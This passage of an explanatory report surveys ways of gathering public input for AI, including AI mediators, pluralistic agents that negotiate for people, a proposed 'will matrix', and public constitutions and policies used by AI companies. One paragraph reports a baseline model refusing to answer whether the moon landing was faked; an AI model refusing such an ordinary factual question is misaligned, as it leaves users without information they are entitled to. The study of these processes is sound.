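PROSE came first every time, and its slates had fewer breaches of proportionality. However, GPT-4o produced the scores, using a separate and more elaborate prompt, because the researchers could not ask the people who had written the comments. The obesity result is a reason for caution, because a model that had read none of the reviews scored higher than the same model with all of them, and PROSE's lead over the model without reviews was not statistically significant. Either the reviews were predictable or the scoring was not very sensitive to what these particular people thought.

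Evidence from actual participants is less favourable. An earlier version of generative social choice produced five statements on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Revel and Pénigaud note that participants liked these about as much as statements a model wrote from a simple prompt. Generative social choice still has the advantage that anyone can inspect its rule for dividing the statements among different views.

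AI mediators draft a single statement that the whole group can accept. In the best-known one, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, members of a small group write their opinions and a model drafts perhaps 32 candidate statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a ranked-voting rule uses those predictions to pick the leading candidates. Members rank these themselves and criticise the winner, and the system drafts a revision.

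*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants endorsed these statements more than those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards. The simulated election contributed most to these results, so the quality of the predictions mattered more than the drafting. At first the statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their size, but after the critiques they gave minorities extra weight. A common statement suits people who have to agree on something, while a slate is more useful to an official who needs to know where the public disagrees.

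### Standing in for participants

The Habermas Machine still needs people to turn up and respond. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a system that needs people only at the start. A pluralistic agent is an AI agent that interviews a person about their views and then represents that person in a discussion with other agents. This could let people contribute to far more decisions than they have time for, including technical ones.

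In the main experiment, 746 Americans each went through three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, their agent spoke for them. In another, a single model interviewed them and set the budget on its own. In the third, which the researchers call direct discussion, participants spoke for themselves. The other parties were four AI agents playing invented people, so no participant deliberated with another human.

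Most participants preferred to speak for themselves. On a ten-point scale, direct discussion averaged 7.6, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single model 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the pluralistic agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in fairness was not statistically significant.

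The 68% figure depends on the measure of satisfaction. It matches the questionnaire participants filled in after each process, but the same calculation gives about 58% for the final side-by-side comparison and 40% for the ratings given during the discussions. Agents were clearly better than the single model on all three measures, but it is less certain how close they came to direct participation.

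Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately. Some still disliked having no say after the interview, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which they had not experienced in the study.

The most serious objection comes from a separate experiment in which Anthis and colleagues simulated 5,947 discussions. They varied the instructions that invented people gave their agents, then measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers, and when they spoke later. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four other companies' models, and agents on Mistral Large had less.

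Skill with prompts or access to a better model could give some participants more influence than others, unlike in a vote, where prompting skill makes no difference. 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about people manipulating the system in this way. Limits on message length and a random speaking order would partly address the problem. Giving everyone the same model would remove the advantage of having a better one, but everyone would then depend on one company's product.

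Agents may also agree too easily. When the researchers first had them write policies in ordinary prose, every discussion ended in agreement at the earliest possible round. The researchers then switched to budgets to force a conflict, since money for one priority had to come from another. A real group would rarely agree that quickly on how to govern AI.

### When the result stops being the group's own

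In a footnote to *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (2023), Ovadya says his definition allows responses from facilitators or generative models, provided that the system treats them just like participants' responses and potentially flags where they came from. People therefore vote on these responses and can reject them.

The Habermas Machine mostly meets the rule because members rank the final candidates, although the system has already used predicted rankings to eliminate the others. PROSE's slates did not meet it in the tests, since none of the people they were meant to represent had voted on them. A convener could fix that by labelling the statements as machine-written and putting them to a vote on Polis, and could do the same with the main claims in a summary. Pluralistic agents are further from the rule because they make the arguments and react to each other's, so the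 group never judges the outcome unless someone adds a vote at the end.

Small and colleagues put vote prediction at the speculative, high-risk end of their list, even though it leaves every participant's words unchanged. Ovadya's rule helps explain why, because the predictions replace the judgements that make a response the group's own. Predictions are easier to defend as a way of finding promising responses than as the final count. In the example of 1,000 people, the convener could use them to pick the ten leading responses and then ask everyone to vote on all ten. That would double the number of votes each person casts, but the published percentages would no longer depend on predictions.

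## Using group input to decide how AI should behave

Most organizers using collective response systems have been governments, civic groups and peace negotiators. Since 2023, AI companies and researchers have also used the systems to ask the public how AI models should behave. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* makes the most ambitious argument for this, proposing that the most powerful AI systems should act on the "will of humanity".

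### The argument for a will matrix

Konya and colleagues start from the value judgement that humanity should keep and expand its ability to choose its own future. They don't try to persuade readers who would rather leave that choice to a superior machine. If one set of goals is to guide every powerful system, from governments to AI, whoever chooses those goals largely determines the future. They conclude that humanity itself should choose them.

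They base their definition of will on that of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, the last desire or aversion a person has before acting. They extend it to everything a person would prefer, after thinking it over, across all possible futures.

To make this storable on a computer, they propose a will matrix, with a row for every living person and a column for every "item", which can be anything that describes a possible future, such as a wish, a moral rule or a video of a planned city. Each cell records how well the item fits that person's considered preferences. A vote matrix from Polis or Remesh is a tiny sample of the will matrix.

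The will matrix also gives a way to compare futures. If *w*ᵢⱼ is how well item *j* fits person *i*, and *m*ⱼₖ is how well item *j* matches future *k*, then:

person *i*'s alignment with future *k* = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *m*ⱼₖ

Suppose Ana's scores are 1 for safer streets and −0.5 for higher taxes. A future that matches safer streets at 0.8 and higher taxes at 0.6 scores (1 × 0.8) + (−0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5 for her.

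Votes can fill in the matrix only if people cast them deliberately and voluntarily, and everyone understands what effect the votes will have. Konya and colleagues say that elections meet this condition, and they cite the consultations in Taiwan and Libya as examples of collective response systems that can meet it. An opinion poll that nobody intends to act on does not meet it.

People could fill in very little of the matrix. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people contributes one item and needs ten seconds to judge an item. Someone who voted nonstop for a year would cast about 3.2 million votes, filling 0.04% of a row. If everyone did the same, they would fill 0.04% of the matrix in a year and need more than thirty lifetimes to finish it. Software would have to predict almost all the rest, and someone would have to decide which items people should judge.

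The final step is to have powerful systems act on the matrix. In simplified form, the ideal system chooses the action with the highest value of:

Σₖ P(future *k*, given the action) × φ(future *k*, will of humanity)

P is the probability that the action leads to that future, and φ is how well the future fits the will of humanity as a whole. Calculating φ requires an aggregation rule, which sets how to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this but take no firm position on which rule is right. This is a large gap, because the rule determines the result whenever people want different things.

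### Is there a collective will to find?

Revel and Pénigaud agree that a democracy should respond to what its people want, but they deny that a collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. In their example, seven voters rank three options. Four rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. A wins if only first choices count. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, B wins by nine points to eight. Both rules are reasonable, and the votes don't show which is correct.

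A supporter of the will matrix can reply that it records individual wills and does not require them to add up to a single one. The convener can also choose the rule openly and check whether the same option wins under several rules. That helps with easy cases, but an AI system that has to act would still need a rule for the hard ones.

Revel and Pénigaud's second objection applies to the individual cells of the matrix. What people say they want depends on the options in front of them and on who is watching, so a secret ballot and a public one can give different results. Konya and colleagues accept that the matrix is at best an approximation, and they separate the well-informed part of a person's will from the part based on factual mistakes. But better information would not remove this problem, because a well-informed person may still vote one way in private and another in public, and the matrix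 has only one cell for both.

The two papers disagree most sharply about what should happen to the results. Revel and Pénigaud warn that making the results binding would be "profoundly disempowering", because a system that supposedly embodies what people want is harder to challenge than a representative who claims to speak for them. They also argue that people can't give informed consent to a decision process they don't understand, and that a language model can't be held responsible for its choices. They would use the results to help a society understand itself, and leave decisions to institutions that have to justify them.

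The objection about understanding is stronger against a language model's summary than against Polis's multiplication of support rates, which anyone can check. The objection to binding results is serious for any AI that acts directly on a will matrix, especially a matrix made mostly of predictions, because people might have no chance to object before the AI acts. It is much weaker when group input is used only as advice. However, Revel and Pénigaud's solution relies on accountable public institutions. When an AI company treats public input as advice, executives whom the public did not elect still make the decision.

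### Three policies for AI assistants

In May 2023 OpenAI launched a programme of grants for experiments in democratic input to AI. With support from the programme, Konya and colleagues used Remesh to develop policies on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. Each policy took about two weeks and went through five steps:

1. **Learning public views.** Between 250 and 300 Americans read background material, discussed the issue in a collective dialogue and said what they wanted.
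2. **Drafting.** GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, turned the responses with the highest max-min bridging agreement into 30 to 40 policy clauses. The facilitators chose 7 to 15 of them.
3. **Expert revision.** Specialists such as doctors and UN staff suggested improvements.
4. **Public revision.** Another 250 to 300 people commented on the draft and gave reasons for and against it.
5. **Evaluation.** A further 1,000 people read the final policy and the main arguments on both sides, then voted.

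In step 2, software scored each clause by how well the public's responses justified it. It found the response that best supported the clause, and GPT-4 rated from 0 to 1 how strongly the clause followed from that response (entailment). The software then multiplied this rating by the response's max-min bridging agreement:

clause score = entailment × bridging agreement

For example, one clause required the assistant to link to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The entailment was 0.8 and the bridging agreement was 0.6, so the clause scored 0.48. The response behind it applied only to users who clearly meant to base a health decision on the information, and it also said the assistant should recommend seeing a professional. The clause left out both points. Nobody had voted on the clause itself yet, so the score doesn't mean that 48% of any group supported it.

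The final vote fixed that problem by asking people about the actual text. All three policies did well:

| Policy | Recruitment cost | Overall support | Lowest group | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | $12,000 | 75% | 70% | 78% | 72% | 74% |
| Wars and conflicts | $9,651 | 81% | 75% | 85% | 79% | 77% |
| Vaccines | $9,544 | 78% | 72% | 87% | 76% | 72% |

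Each demographic group had at least 100 people, so the margin of error for the smallest group was about nine points. The costs cover only recruiting participants, so a company that also had to pay facilitators and experts would spend more.

The vaccine policy won support from 72% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats, which is impressive, though much of it was hard to oppose. The clause requiring the assistant to suggest consulting a medical professional got 94%. The least popular clause, at 64%, covered what to do when there is no medical consensus, which is where people most need a policy. Voters also weren't offered a rival policy, such as one written by a company's own staff, so the results don't show that public input made the policies more popular.

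Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the wording was often too loose to implement directly and that the process offers no way to make a necessary decision when there is no consensus. They also accept that facilitators had a lot of influence. Facilitators wrote the questions and background material, picked the clauses, found experts through personal contacts, and decided which criticisms to act on. The sample was less representative than its size suggests, since only 7% of participants were Hispanic, compared with 19% of the population, and participants were more excited about AI than Americans in general.

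The team also looked for signs that taking part changed people's minds. After the first two dialogues, more participants said the public had useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. In the third, support for each policy rose after people evaluated its clauses one by one. The dialogues had no control group, so these changes could come from real deliberation, greater familiarity with the text, or a wish to please the organisers.

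### A constitution written on Polis

The Remesh experiments produced policies but did not train a model on them. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on group input. They worked for Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology. They used constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. During training, an AI compares responses against the principles, and the model learns to produce responses that fit them best.

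The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults and asked them to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis. The instructions said the results would be used to train a chatbot, so the votes came closer to having the known effect that the will matrix requires.

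Huang and colleagues made many choices along the way:

- They screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. A survey that March had found that only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so this may have excluded a sizeable minority.
- They wrote 21 statements to start the conversation, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.
- They removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275. One rejected statement said that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.
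- They ranked the rest by group-informed consensus and kept the highest until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, roughly what a statement gets if 85% of each of the two opinion groups support it.
- They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

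They then trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

The two models were almost equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the other model. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. Their ratings for harm differed by 22 points, which was barely significant. It is unclear which model did better, because the paper labels the scale "harmlessness" in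 the text and "harmfulness" in the table. The gap is small, since a 22-point difference on this scale means raters would prefer one model about 53% of the time.

The public model's answers also resembled Americans' political opinions slightly less, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. This fits participants' request for an impartial assistant rather than one that repeated their views. The public model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

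These results show that public input can go into training without making a model less capable. They are weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how well it followed its constitution. The researchers also left it to the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

### Public goals, expert rules

A member of the public may know what a chatbot should achieve but not how. For example, someone may want a user in a health crisis to survive but prefer a response that would make things worse. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) argue that asking people to judge responses or detailed rules mixes up their goals with their predictions of what will work, so two people who want the same thing may appear to disagree. They propose that the public choose the objectives and experts write the rules for meeting them.

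The researchers tested this on three kinds of mental health conversation, from general questions to high-risk situations. About 300 Americans took part in a Remesh dialogue, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from the responses with the most bridging support. Seven mental health experts revised the drafts, and about 300 other Americans voted on them. The researchers kept only objectives with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group. The final sets had 96% to 98% support overall and at least 92% in every demographic group.

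The experts then helped to write between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who said it would help minus the share who said it would hurt, averaged over the objectives. The weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65. To score a chatbot's response, a language model rates how well it follows each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and software takes the weighted average:

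score = Σ(rating × weight) / Σ(weight)

If a response follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.5.

On 65 test responses, these scores correlated at 0.841 with experts' judgements of how well the responses met the objectives. Given one response that experts judged good and one they judged bad, the score would rank the good one higher about 96% of the time. This is promising for an inexpensive automatic check, but 65 responses is a small test and the researchers did not use the scores to train a model.

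Konya and colleagues suspect that support for the objectives reached 96% because they had separated goals from predictions. An earlier mental health policy made with the 2023 process had 76% support. But broad goals are also easier to agree on because they leave the hard choices for later. Nearly everyone might want a chatbot to keep people safe and respect their privacy, yet disagree about whether it should alert someone when a user mentions suicide. If experts write that rule, they are making a value judgement as well as a prediction. The public did not vote on the rules, so the 96% figure doesn't show how many people would support the chatbot's behaviour. A convener could ask the public to vote on the few rules where the objectives conflict.

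### Who decides what to adopt

At least one of these exercises changed a deployed model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited the research on collective constitutional AI. Anthropic chose that principle and had no obligation to adopt the rest of the public's list.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution. It relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles, according to Azar (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped write it, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. One-sentence rules from a Polis conversation would be harder to insert into such a document.

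OODA Loop reported that OpenAI's grant programme led to a permanent Collective Alignment team to build public input into the company's products. The team's work centres on the Model Spec, which *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes as a document specifying how OpenAI wants its models to behave. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people. It then published a fuller exercise in August 2025.

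In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their ranking. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is only a rough measure of support for the Model Spec, because the ranking model had already learned from human preferences and may have relied on them where the document was vague.

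Participants ranked machine-written responses and did not vote on each other's ideas, so this was not a collective response system. Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. OpenAI said it would adopt some, deferred others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. The exercise led to changes in the document that guides deployed models, but OpenAI did not report how much this changed the models' behaviour. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

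The Collective Intelligence Project has worked on a larger scale. Its Global Dialogues held six rounds in 2025 with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries, according to its *Democracy and AI*. The organization also turns public priorities into tests of AI models. In one project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 107 criteria for judging political bias, with over 70% agreement across political groups.

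The organisation reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used findings from the dialogues, and that its tests influenced how companies tuned and released models. It does not name a model that changed or describe the change, so outsiders can't check how much influence it had. Fifty-eight per cent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, which gives some support to Revel and Pénigaud's worry about deference.

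There is public demand for more than an advisory role. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI development. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against. Voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

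In the exercises by Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies could refuse any result. Some power to refuse is reasonable, since a thousand people judging single conversations may not think about risks such as mass manipulation, which OpenAI considered in its review. But a company could promise in advance to reply publicly to every proposal that passes a set level of support, and to explain each refusal. Participants would then know what effect their votes would have, as Konya and colleagues require, without the binding results that Revel and Pénigaud fear.
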